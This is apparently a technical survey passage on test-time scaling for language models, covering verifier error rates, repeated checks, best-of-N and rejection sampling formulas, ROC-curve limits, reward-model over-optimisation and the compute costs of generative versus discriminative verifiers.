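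A verifier's false positive rate also depends on which model generated the solutions. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, including GSM8K, and found that verifiers accepted wrong solutions more often when these resembled the solutions they would write themselves. Models gained least from checking their own work, more from checks by other models in the same family, and most from checks by models in a different family. One possible reason is that some models already check their work while solving, so a second check by the same model may find little that the first missed. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

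### Checking one solution several times

When a single check is unreliable, running several and accepting a solution if most of them accept it works very well, provided the checks err independently. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a majority of three independent checks accepts 97.2% of correct solutions and 2.8% of wrong ones, which raises the ceiling in the running example from 50% to 79%. The same reasoning underlies the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, which states that the probability that a majority of independent voters is right approaches 1 as their number grows, if each voter is right more often than not.

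Checks of the same solution are rarely independent, because a mistake that escapes one check is likely to escape the next. Let T_k be the chance that a majority of k checks accepts a correct solution and F_k the chance that it accepts a wrong one, where k is odd. Since the ceiling depends on the ratio of the two rates, k checks give a lower ceiling than one check exactly when

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1

Repeated checking therefore lowers accuracy when it increases the acceptance of wrong solutions (F_k) by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones (T_k). An increase in F_k does not necessarily lower accuracy, because T_k may increase by a larger factor.

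Iyengar explains how this can happen by giving each solution its own probability q of passing a single check. A majority of many checks almost always accepts solutions with q above one half and almost never accepts those below. In one invented case, 60% of the wrong solutions are convincing, with q = 0.75, and the rest have q = 0.05. A single check accepts 47% of wrong solutions, while a majority of very many checks accepts 60%. If every check accepts the same 90% of correct solutions, the majority accepts more wrong solutions but no more correct ones, and with p = 0.4 the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If the wrong solutions stay the same but every correct solution has q = 0.6, the majority accepts all the correct solutions instead of 60% of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

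Real judges may or may not meet this condition. Iyengar used recorded verdicts from eight language-model judges on solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and treated each check as the verdict of a randomly chosen judge. The solutions were to the 500 MATH problems in MATH-500 and 646 science questions from GPQA.

| Effect of going from one check to nine | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong solutions | multiplied by 1.05 | multiplied by 0.75 |
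| Acceptance of correct solutions | multiplied by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.07 |
| Questions whose ceiling moved | 61% fell | 86% rose |
| Average ceiling | unchanged at about 72% | from 57% to 64% |
| Change in selected-answer accuracy | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a single check accepted 50.7% of wrong solutions, and a majority vote of nine checks accepted 53.4%. A third of the 11,015 wrong solutions were approved by at least six of the eight judges, so checking again mostly repeated the error. On GPQA, the gain grew from 1.2 points with four samples to 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. That pattern fits a change in the accuracy ceiling, which matters more as accuracy approaches it.

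Using different models as judges does not remove the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much nine judges from seven model families err on the same items. If their errors have an average correlation of φ, k judges carry about as much information as

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent ones. The measured correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

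Kohli's main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. People disagree about many of these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible answers, which is less likely in mathematics. But shared errors also occur on other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges amount to 3.5 independent ones, and finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

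### What the formula assumes

The formula allows checks of the same solution to be correlated, since T_k and F_k can replace t and f. But it assumes that different samples for the same question are independent, both in their correctness and in the verdicts they get. This assumption fails if the generator reads its rejected attempts before trying again, or if the verifier compares the candidates with each other. Iyengar also warns that duplicate or near-duplicate answers may bias the predictions, especially at large N.

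Repeated answers make it especially misleading to use one average f for a whole benchmark. Many wrong samples may share a single mistake that the verifier either always accepts or always rejects, which makes f very high on some questions and very low on others. Suppose p = 0.1 and t = 0.9 on every question. If f is 10% everywhere, the ceiling is 50%. If f is 100% on a tenth of the questions and zero on the rest, its average is still 10%, but the ceiling is 9% on that tenth and 100% on the rest, for an average of 91%.

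Average error rates also gave inaccurate predictions in practice. With judge error rates pooled over all GPQA questions, Iyengar's formula predicted that nine checks would add 10.0 points at 64 samples, about twice the actual gain of 4.8. With separate rates for each question in the pilot, it predicted 4.6. The pooled prediction was too high because the judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question.

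### Checking the arithmetic with code

Since f limits accuracy so strongly, it makes sense to look for mistakes that a more reliable check could remove, such as arithmetic errors. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) asked two small Llama models to check additions and subtractions of three to ten three-digit numbers. Half of the equations were correct, and the rest had results that were off by at most 5%. As the calculations got longer, the three-billion-parameter model coped, but the one-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped sharply. Most of that drop disappeared when the smaller model wrote a short program to do the check.

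Kang and colleagues built this into a two-stage filter. For each solution, the small model writes code that repeats the calculation, and an interpreter runs it. The procedure discards solutions that fail, then a reward model scores the rest and a score-weighted vote chooses the answer. Because solutions must also pass the code check, neither t nor f can rise. The ceiling in an accept-or-reject system rises if the filter removes a larger fraction of the wrong solutions that would otherwise pass than of the correct ones. If it removed half of those wrong solutions and 5% of the correct ones, the ceiling in the running example would rise from 50% to 66%. Kang and colleagues prove a special case of the formula, where p = 0.5 and the ceiling is t/(t + f).

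With 64 solutions per problem on MATH-500, a one-billion-parameter verifier with the filter beat an eight-billion-parameter verifier without it. With the filter, a one-billion-parameter Llama generator also beat an eight-billion-parameter one, though the larger model gave only a single greedy answer. The code check used about 611 tokens per solution, compared with 4,431 for a written verification.

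The gains were smaller on GSM8K, where the verifiers already did well, and uneven on MATH-500. The filter helped most with algebra, number theory and counting, and with problems of medium difficulty. It lowered accuracy in geometry and on the hardest level of problems, where the ceiling is likely to be lowest. It also cannot recover a correct solution that it has wrongly rejected.

This kind of filter does not catch mistakes in setting up the problem, such as those in the two failed kennel solutions. Unless the second stage catches them, f stays above zero on such questions even if the code checks every calculation perfectly.

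## Why top-score selection can level off or decline

Best-of-N selects more strictly as N grows. With ten samples, it returns a solution from roughly the top tenth of the generator's output, as ranked by the verifier, and with 1,000 samples, one from roughly the top thousandth. Its accuracy at large N therefore depends on what share of the highest-scoring solutions are correct.

### A formula for best-of-N

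Iyengar gives an exact formula for a single question when the scores fall into ordered bins, such as whole numbers from 0 to 10. It uses these symbols:

- r_c[b] is the probability that a sample is correct and scores in bin b.
- r_w[b] is the probability that a sample is wrong and scores in bin b.
- r[b] = r_c[b] + r_w[b] is the probability that a sample scores in bin b.
- R_b is the probability that a sample scores in bin b or lower, and R_(b−1) is the probability that it scores below bin b (zero for the lowest bin).
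- P_N is the probability that best-of-N returns a correct solution.

The formula takes three steps:

1. All N samples score in bin b or lower with probability R_b^N, and all score below bin b with probability R_(b−1)^N. The difference is the chance that the highest score is in bin b.
2. In that case the procedure picks at random among the samples in bin b, and its pick is correct with probability r_c[b]/r[b].
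3. Multiplying these and adding up the bins gives:

   P_N = sum over b of (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) × r_c[b]/r[b]

As N grows, R_b^N approaches zero for every bin below the highest one the generator reaches. P_N therefore approaches the fraction of solutions in that highest bin that are correct.

Here is an invented question where that share is low:

| Score | Correct | Wrong | Share of the bin that is correct |
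|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 0.55 | 15% |
| Middle | 0.29 | 0.05 | 85% |
| Top | 0.001 | 0.009 | 10% |

Single-sample accuracy is 39%. The values of R_b are 0.65, 0.99 and 1, and the formula simplifies to:

P_N = 0.10 + 0.753 × 0.99^N − 0.699 × 0.65^N

The last term is the accuracy lost when every sample has a low score. It nearly vanishes within ten samples, so accuracy rises quickly at first. The middle term shrinks by only 1% with each extra sample, as a top-scoring solution becomes more likely to appear and be chosen. Accuracy peaks at 77% with nine samples, then falls to 38% with 100 and 10% with 1,000, even though coverage is already above 99% with ten.

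### Finding solutions that fool the verifier

Cobbe and colleagues attributed their peak at 400 samples to larger searches finding wrong solutions with high scores. The formula lets us test whether that is enough to cause a decline. The next table changes only the example's top bin, which holds about 1% of the samples. Judgment accuracy is calculated assuming that the verifier accepts solutions with middle or top scores.

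| Top bin (correct, wrong) | Judgment accuracy | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.009 | 84% | 39% | 77% | 38% | 10% |
| 0.0085, 0.0015 | 85% | 40% | 84% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.010, 0 | 85% | 40% | 86% | 95% | 100% |

The three verifiers are almost equally good at judging single solutions, but as the number of samples grows, accuracy drops sharply with one, levels off with another and reaches 100% with the third. In the second row, 1,000 samples include at least one wrong top-scoring solution 78% of the time, yet accuracy doesn't fall because correct top-scoring solutions outnumber wrong ones by almost six to one. Wrong top-scoring solutions therefore lower accuracy only when the share of correct solutions at the top is below the accuracy that best-of-N has already reached.

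The same holds for continuous scores. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong solutions follow bell curves centred on 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-N accuracy then approaches 100% as N grows, because the ratio of correct to wrong solutions keeps rising with the score. If the wrong solutions' curve is 1.5 times as wide, accuracy approaches zero, because almost all solutions with extremely high scores are wrong. Yet a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one almost as often in the second case (71% of the time) as in the first (76%).

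With real verifiers, picking the highest-scoring solution can be more or less accurate than picking among solutions that pass a simple accept-or-reject check. Iyengar compared the two methods on solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with scores from Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, picking the highest score gave 86–93% accuracy with 4 to 64 samples, compared with about 81% for picking among solutions that language-model judges accepted. On the GPQA science questions, picking the highest score gave about 43%, compared with 46–49% for a single judge check per solution.

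### What the ROC curve determines

A verifier that scores solutions has a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f at every acceptance threshold. The ROC curve plots t against f, starting near the origin at the strictest threshold and ending at f = t = 1, where the verifier accepts everything. Random scores give a diagonal line. The area under the curve, A, is a common summary of verifier quality. It equals the probability that a random correct solution scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. In the worked example, A is 0.82.

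According to a proof in *ROC-n-reroll*, single-sample accuracy p and the ROC curve fully determine the accuracy of both best-of-N and rejection sampling on one question. With two samples, the area is all that matters:

P_2 = p² + 2p(1 − p)A

Either both samples are correct, or exactly one is and it wins with probability A. In the worked example this gives 54%. For larger N, the whole curve matters:

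P_N = 1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫ ψ(f)^(N−1) df, with ψ(f) = p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)

The integral runs from f = 0 to f = 1, and ψ(f) is the chance that a sample scores below the threshold at f. Best-of-N fails when a wrong sample outscores the other N − 1, and the integral adds up the chance of this over every score the wrong sample could have. When N is large, ψ(f)^(N−1) is close to zero except where f is tiny, so the integral depends almost entirely on the part of the curve near the origin.

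If m is the slope of the curve at the origin, the limit is:

accuracy at large N = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

This is the ceiling for a fixed threshold with t/f replaced by m, the value that t/f approaches at the strictest thresholds. In the worked example, m is 0.17. Multiplying the generator's odds of about 0.64 to 1 by m gives odds of 1 to 9, or 10% accuracy. The one exception is that accuracy approaches 100% if some correct solutions outscore every wrong one.

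The shape of the curve also determines whether accuracy can fall. The slope over a range of scores is proportional to the ratio of correct to wrong solutions in that range. If the curve is concave, its slope never increases from left to right, so higher-scoring solutions are always at least as likely to be correct as lower-scoring ones. The researchers prove that best-of-N accuracy never falls in this case. In the worked example, the slopes are 0.17, 9.0 and 0.28, so the curve is not concave.

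If accuracy never fell on any single question as samples were added, the average across questions could not fall either. So unless the 2021 decline after 400 samples was sampling noise, the verifier must have had a non-concave curve on at least some questions, where certain higher-scoring solutions were less often correct than lower-scoring ones. This supports Cobbe and colleagues' explanation, although it does not show why the wrong solutions scored so well.

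A ROC curve for a whole benchmark can hide this problem because it includes comparisons between solutions to different questions, whereas best-of-N only compares solutions to the same question. Iyengar measured the area under the ROC curve for scores that a language model gave to attempted fixes for software bugs. The area was 0.79 with all the bugs pooled and 0.75 within individual bugs. Easier bugs had higher average scores, so part of the verifier's apparent skill came from recognising easy bugs.

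### Rejection sampling with a rising threshold

To make rejection sampling use a larger budget, one can raise the threshold. The average number of samples drawn, C, is 1 divided by the chance that the verifier accepts a sample:

C = 1 / [pt + (1 − p)f]

accuracy = C × p × t

If the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples. For example, with a perfect verifier and a probability p = 0.1 that each sample is correct, rejection sampling draws ten samples on average and always returns a correct solution. Best-of-10 is right only 65% of the time, because it draws all ten samples even when the first is correct and stops after ten even when none is. The advantage disappears as the number of samples grows, since the accuracy of both methods then depends on the ROC curve's slope at the origin and approaches the same limit.

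The worked example shows why the condition on the curve matters. Accepting middle and top scores takes 2.9 samples on average and gives 83% accuracy, compared with 64% for best-of-3. But accepting only top scores takes 100 samples on average and gives 10%, compared with 38% for best-of-100. Raising the threshold too far lowers accuracy, just as drawing too many samples does, and in this example the drop comes sooner. A user who noticed the drop could return to the lower threshold and its 83% accuracy.

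Rejection sampling is also less convenient. The threshold controls the number of samples only indirectly, some questions take far more samples than average, and stopping at the first accepted solution makes it hard to generate many solutions in parallel.

*ROC-n-reroll* used Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and verifiers, on GSM8K and MATH-500. The generators sampled at temperature 1 with five worked examples in the prompt. The verifiers reasoned through each solution before scoring it from 0 to 10, and the researchers usually averaged five scores per solution.

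For each of a few GSM8K questions, they drew 1,000 solutions, estimated the ROC curves and found that the predicted accuracies closely matched simulated runs. On one question, with Llama-3.2-3B as the generator, rejection sampling remained more accurate than best-of-N even though one verifier's curve was not entirely concave. The error was below one percentage point even where the mismatch with the theory was most visible. The simulations resampled the same 1,000 solutions used to estimate the curves, so the close match confirms the formulas but does not test how well they predict accuracy on new samples.

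The researchers then ran both methods on the full test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B writing the solutions and Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B checking them. They stopped rejection sampling after 25 samples and counted a question as wrong if the verifier had accepted none of them. On both benchmarks, rejection sampling was more accurate at small budgets, and best-of-N caught up at larger ones. The theorem did not guarantee this result, because it covers only single questions. With one threshold for a whole benchmark, rejection sampling also draws more samples for questions where few solutions pass, which may raise or lower accuracy.

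### Why early accuracy does not fix later accuracy

The first gains and the eventual limit depend on opposite ends of the ROC curve. With a lenient threshold, rejection sampling rejects only the worst-scoring solutions. If all of these are wrong, accuracy at first rises by p for each one-sample increase in the average number drawn, but if they are wrong no more often than the rest, it does not rise at all. The eventual limit depends on how the verifier ranks the best-scoring solutions, which cannot be inferred from these early gains.

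The same separation appears on GSM8K. On one question, best-of-N accuracy was almost identical across verifiers up to three samples and then diverged. On the full test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B gave equal accuracy for small budgets, but a gap opened as the budgets grew.

*ROC-n-reroll* proves that if best-of-N accuracy has a limit below 100%, altering a tiny part of the score distribution can move that limit to zero or to 100% while changing accuracy up to any fixed N by an arbitrarily small amount. For instance, in the worked example, where p is 0.39, one in every 6,000 wrong solutions could be given the highest score of all. A set of 100 samples would have only about a 1% chance of containing such a solution, so accuracy up to N = 100 would change by at most about one percentage point. As N grows without limit, however, the set would almost always contain one, and accuracy would fall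 to zero. Scoring a tiny share of the correct solutions above all the wrong ones instead would raise the limit to 100%.

Assuming a concave curve rules out a decline but still leaves the upper end open. For concave curves made of straight segments, the error rate of best-of-N has the form:

error rate = (1 − p) × weighted average of x^(N−1)

The weights and the values of x, which lie between 0 and 1, depend on the verifier. A component with x = 1 is an error that remains however many samples are drawn. One with x = 0.9999 shrinks by only 1% over the first hundred samples but has almost vanished after 100,000. It would therefore be hard to tell from an experiment with 100 samples whether accuracy will level off or keep improving.

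These proofs concern what is possible for an arbitrary verifier, and forecasts may still work for particular ones. Iyengar used pilots of two to six attempts per bug to forecast top-score accuracy on the software bugs for up to 16 attempts. The binned formula, with score distributions estimated from the pilot, had an average error of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a fitted power law. The binned formula is the right one, but it forecast less accurately, perhaps because small pilots contain so few of the highest scores. In the worked example, a pilot of 32 samples would contain no samples from the top bin 72% of the time.

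### Over-optimising a reward model

Much of the earlier evidence for a decline comes from reward models for general instructions, which developers train on people's choices between two responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when best-of-N relies too heavily on such a model. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true quality of each response. They trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which responses the gold model would score higher.

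As N increased, the gold score of the response with the highest proxy score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the curve as:

gold score = d(α − βd), with d = √[log N − (N − 1)/N]

Here d measures how far selection shifts the responses away from the generator's usual ones, log is the natural logarithm, and α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The formula was chosen using data up to N = 1,000 and still held when tested up to N = 60,000. Over that range d increases only from 2.4 to 3.2, so the extrapolation is smaller than it seems. Larger proxies and more training data both gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation. Changing the generator from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely moved the peak.

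They also showed that ordinary noise cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. The expected true quality then rises in a straight line with the proxy score, by this fraction of each increase:

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

If true quality and the noise in the proxy score have equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy score is a gain in true quality. This noise makes selection less effective but never causes true quality to fall. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to proxies failing on responses unlike their training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

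Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar design to study the effect of the amount of training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They ranked up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They increased the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score reached at any N. This score grew roughly with √(log M), which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but M itself fitted badly.

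They also proved an upper bound on the improvement for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards:

improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2qM)])

K is the square of Gao and colleagues' d, σ is the spread of the true rewards, and q is the share of all possible responses relevant to a given prompt. Since K is close to log N − 1 for large N, the bound stops rising once N is a few times qM. Doubling the training data therefore roughly doubles the number of samples at which this happens. Running out of information explains a plateau, but a decline requires scores that are actively misleading.

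These experiments measured graded quality on general prompts, so their peaks say little about where accuracy on mathematics would peak.

### Bounding the loss and preventing the fall

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived limits on how much accuracy best-of-N can lose. Let ε² be the mean squared difference between the verifier's score and the truth (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), averaged over the generator's ordinary samples. For right-or-wrong answers, their bound on the shortfall from perfect accuracy is, apart from constant factors:

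shortfall ≤ e^(−pN) + √(N × ε²)

The first term is roughly the chance that no sample is correct, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term grows with N because best-of-N can make any solution up to N times as likely as in a single draw. If the verifier's errors are concentrated on solutions the generator rarely produces, selection can multiply their effect by up to N. With ε = 0.01, the second term is 10 percentage points at N = 100 and 100 points at N = 10,000, where the bound is uninformative.

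A growing upper bound does not show that accuracy falls. But Huang and colleagues also proved that, for any large enough N, the loss in some cases is about √(N × ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. A small average error therefore cannot guarantee good results at large N, though a particular verifier may do much better than the worst case.

Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, stops the procedure from concentrating entirely on the highest score:

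1. Draw N solutions and score them.
2. Give each solution a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if its score is below λ. The user chooses β, and the algorithm sets the cutoff λ so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through a set of solutions, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

For the ten kennel solutions from the beginning of this report, β = 0.1 gives a cutoff of 0.55. Three solutions scored above it, at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and their weights give them probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The second and third have the correct answer, 147, so the method is designed to return 147 with probability 60%. Best-of-N always returns 56, the answer from the top-scoring solution. With β = 0.005, only that solution would remain, and both methods would return 56.

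For a fixed β, drawing more samples gives a better estimate of the cutoff but does not keep making selection stricter. Huang and colleagues proved a minimum level of performance that holds for every sufficiently large N. Accuracy that starts above this level can still decline, but not below it. The strength of the guarantee depends on β, and the ideal β depends on the verifier's error, which the user may not know.

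They tested both methods at N = 8,192, using Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, as the generator. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single sample.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, remedy | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
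| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

With the weakest reward model, picking the top-scored of 8,192 solutions to each GSM8K problem was worse than picking one at random, and the remedy removed this loss. Most of the other differences are within the margin of error, and the comparison favors the remedy because it uses the best β for each case. Huang and colleagues expected a small difference, because their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong.

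### When more samples hurt and when they only stop helping

The argument that more samples eventually lower accuracy rests on four premises:

1. The generator sometimes writes wrong solutions that get extremely high scores.
2. N is large enough for these solutions to appear regularly.
3. The procedure returns the single solution with the highest score.
4. The share of correct solutions among the highest scores is lower than the accuracy already reached.

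The first two premises hold for almost any imperfect verifier if N is large enough. A weighted vote or a fixed threshold avoids the third. When best-of-N accuracy on a question levels off below 100%, the last premise fails. Wrong solutions still get the top score, but correct ones get it often enough to keep accuracy steady.

Accuracy can level off because the scores have a maximum. Suppose a prompted verifier gives 10 out of 10 to 30% of the solutions to a question. A set of ten samples then has a 97% chance of containing at least one perfect score. Further samples can tie with it but not beat it, so accuracy settles at the share of correct solutions among those with perfect scores. A verifier with finer scores would distinguish between those solutions, which could raise or lower accuracy depending on how well it ranked them.

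As with majority voting, a benchmark's overall accuracy curve can be flat because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The losses would be visible only in the accuracy on individual questions, or in the share of each question's highest-scoring solutions that are correct.

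## Compute cost: more solutions, larger models or more checking

Two methods that sample the same number of solutions can require very different amounts of computation. A majority vote over 64 solutions needs only those solutions, but a generative verifier that checks each one 32 times must also generate 2,048 verifications. A fair comparison holds the total computation fixed.

### What one question costs

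A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it processes, one multiplication and one addition. Researchers count these as floating-point operations, or FLOPs. For N solutions with V checks each:

total FLOPs ≈ 2N × (P_g × L_g + V × P_v × L_v)

P_g and P_v are the numbers of parameters in the generator and the verifier, and L_g and L_v are the average lengths, in tokens, of a solution and a check. Doubling N doubles the total compute, because each new solution needs its own checks. Doubling the generator's size or the length of its solutions doubles only the first term. The formula leaves out the work of relating each new token to all the earlier ones, so it underestimates the compute needed for long texts.

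Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, simplify this for the case where a single model does both jobs. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, and writing one solution counts as one unit:

cost = N × (1 + λV)

When checking a solution takes as much compute as generating one, λ is 1. A vote over 64 solutions then uses 64 units of compute, as do 8 solutions with 7 checks each, since 8 × (1 + 7) = 64.

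Which of these is better depends on the question. The table uses the two invented questions from the earlier discussion of majority voting. A single sample has a 30% chance of being correct on either question, but one wrong answer makes up 40% of the samples on the first, while no wrong answer makes up more than 10% on the second. A single check accepts 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and the procedure picks at random among the solutions that pass a majority of their checks.

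| Question | 64 solutions, majority vote | 8 solutions, 7 independent checks each | 8 solutions, 7 checks that always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated errors | 17% | 88% | 62% |
| Scattered errors | 97% | 88% | 62% |

Checking does much better than the vote on the first question, where the vote tends to return the common mistake, but does worse on the second. In the last column, repeated checks only repeat the first verdict, so six of the seven add no information.

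Eight solutions may also all be wrong, which happens about 6% of the time on these two questions. If single-sample accuracy were 5%, eight solutions would include a correct one only 34% of the time, compared with 96% for 64 solutions.

### Verifiers that write out their checks

A discriminative verifier, such as the one Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021, reads a solution and outputs a score. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before scoring the solution. In *Generative Verifiers* (2025), Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained Google's Gemma models to write a step-by-step check and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the average probability the model gives to "Yes" over 32 separately sampled checks.

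Writing out its reasoning can help a verifier catch errors, as one GSM8K problem shows. Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both, and a sampled solution applied the discount to $10 instead of $20. A discriminative verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the bundle price itself, found the mistake and gave the solution a score of 0.0015.

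Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73% to 93.4%. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a nine-billion-parameter Gemma verifier checked each solution 32 times, or 512 checks per problem. The 73% appears to be the accuracy of a single Gemini solution, so the gain comes from both drawing 16 solutions and checking them.

The generative verifier's advantage over a discriminative verifier is smaller. On GSM8K, the discriminative verifier needed 1.2 times as many solutions to reach the same accuracy. On MATH, where both verifiers had trained only on grade-school problems, it needed 6.4 times as many, 32 solutions compared with five. However, the generative verifier used 160 written checks on those five solutions.

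Accuracy also depended on the quality of the training checks. Gemini wrote them with a correct solution to compare against, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right verdict. When Gemini had no correct solution, the accuracy of best-of-16 with a seven-billion-parameter verifier fell from 91.7% to 87.8%.

Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, increased the numbers of solutions and checks together. They used reinforcement learning to train a verifier that reasons at length, rewarding it for correct verdicts. They left out problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong, because the verifier could judge those solutions correctly from how hard the problem looked. On solutions to AIME 2024 problems, its judgment accuracy rose from 62.5% to 94.5% during training, and taking the majority verdict over many checks raised it to 97.5%.

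To choose an answer, they group the solutions by final answer and give each answer a score:

score = r − α × ln(NV) / (nV + 1)

Here r is the share of checks that accepted solutions with that answer, n is the number of such solutions, and α sets the size of a penalty for answers with little support. The method becomes a majority vote when α is very large and uses only the verdicts when α is zero.

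They tested the method on AIME 2025, using a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek to generate solutions. A single solution was correct 54.2% of the time. With 16 times the compute, the method reached 70.0%, the same accuracy at which majority voting eventually levelled off. With 256 solutions and 64 checks of each, it reached 83.3%, while coverage was 93.3%.

This last result took 256 × 65, or 16,640, texts per question. Four questions had only one correct solution among the 256. The verifier picked it on one of them and missed it on the other three, which made up the remaining gap. Those three needed spatial reasoning, a weakness of the model that Shi and Jin trained to be the verifier.

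### The same budget spent on voting

Singhi and colleagues argued that comparing methods at equal N makes generative verifiers appear to need less compute than they do. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to solve 128 MATH problems and verified the solutions with a version of the same model fine-tuned on checks written by GPT-4o. With 32 checks per solution, the verifier matched the accuracy of majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But they allowed each check to be twice as long as a solution, so generating and checking one solution took 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 times as much compute as generating it alone.

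At equal compute, voting won at small budgets. The verifier needed eight times as much compute to match the vote, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%, which is at most about five problems. Other models and a harder benchmark gave the same pattern:

| Model | Verifier | Benchmark | Compute needed to match the vote | Largest reported gain, and its compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
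| Llama-3.1-8B | fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 3.8% at 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 5.4% at 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | prompted only | MATH | 4× | 1.7% at 64× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly doubled at 256× |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | prompted only | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% at 16× |

These multiples imply that the crossover for the 8B model on MATH came at roughly 1,000 units of compute, below which voting did better. The model's vote stopped improving at around 128 solutions, or 128 units. Eight times that is 1,024 units, about what 32 solutions with 16 checks each use (32 × 33 = 1,056). The largest setting tested, 256 solutions with 32 checks each, uses 16,640 units, which is 130 times the vote's 128 and fits the reported multiple.

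Above the crossover, checking helped mainly on hard problems. On the most difficult level of MATH, it improved on the vote by up to 30% in relative terms. This fits the invented example, since the vote fails when the most common answer is wrong.

Once a budget is large enough for checking, it still has to be divided. Singhi and colleagues measured accuracy for many combinations of N and V, found the best combination at each budget C, and fitted power laws to the results:

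- best number of solutions: proportional to C^0.57
- best number of checks per solution: proportional to C^0.39

If the compute budget grows tenfold, the number of solutions (N) should grow by a factor of 3.7 and the number of checks per solution (V) by a factor of 2.5. The exponents add up to nearly 1 because checking uses most of the compute when V is large, so total compute is roughly proportional to N × V.

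With the other two models, the number of solutions should also grow faster than the number of checks, though the exponents differed. For solutions and checks respectively, they were 0.75 and 0.32 with Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 with Llama-3.3-70B. The Llama exponents add up to 1.12, so anyone who followed both laws far enough would exceed the compute budget. The laws are rough summaries of the range tested. Shi and Jin also found that the number of solutions should be increased more often than the number of checks, because correct answers to hard questions are rare and a verifier can only select one that has been sampled.

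The compute budget at which verification overtakes voting depends on the verifier. Singhi and colleagues compared their fine-tuned verifier with the same 8B model given only a prompt and two examples. The fine-tuned verifier reached the same accuracy with as little as one-sixteenth of the compute. Most of their good results took at least 32 checks per solution, which suggests that single checks were unreliable. A verifier that needs fewer checks would overtake voting at a smaller budget.

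### Cheap scores combined with a vote

A discriminative verifier avoids most of the computation of checking because it generates no text. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained one with 1.5 billion parameters and used it on solutions from the same 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Shi and Jin used. The verifier reads only the final write-up of each solution, not the long reasoning before it.

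For 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 question, the computation was:

- writing the solutions: 2.0 × 10^16 FLOPs
- scoring them with the small verifier: 4.1 × 10^14 FLOPs, or 2% of the above
- checking each of them once with Heimdall: 3.1 × 10^16 FLOPs

The difference in time is even larger, because a model can read all of a text in parallel but has to write one token at a time. On a single GPU, writing the 32 solutions took 24 minutes, scoring them took 1.7 seconds, and checking each one twice with Heimdall took 57 minutes.

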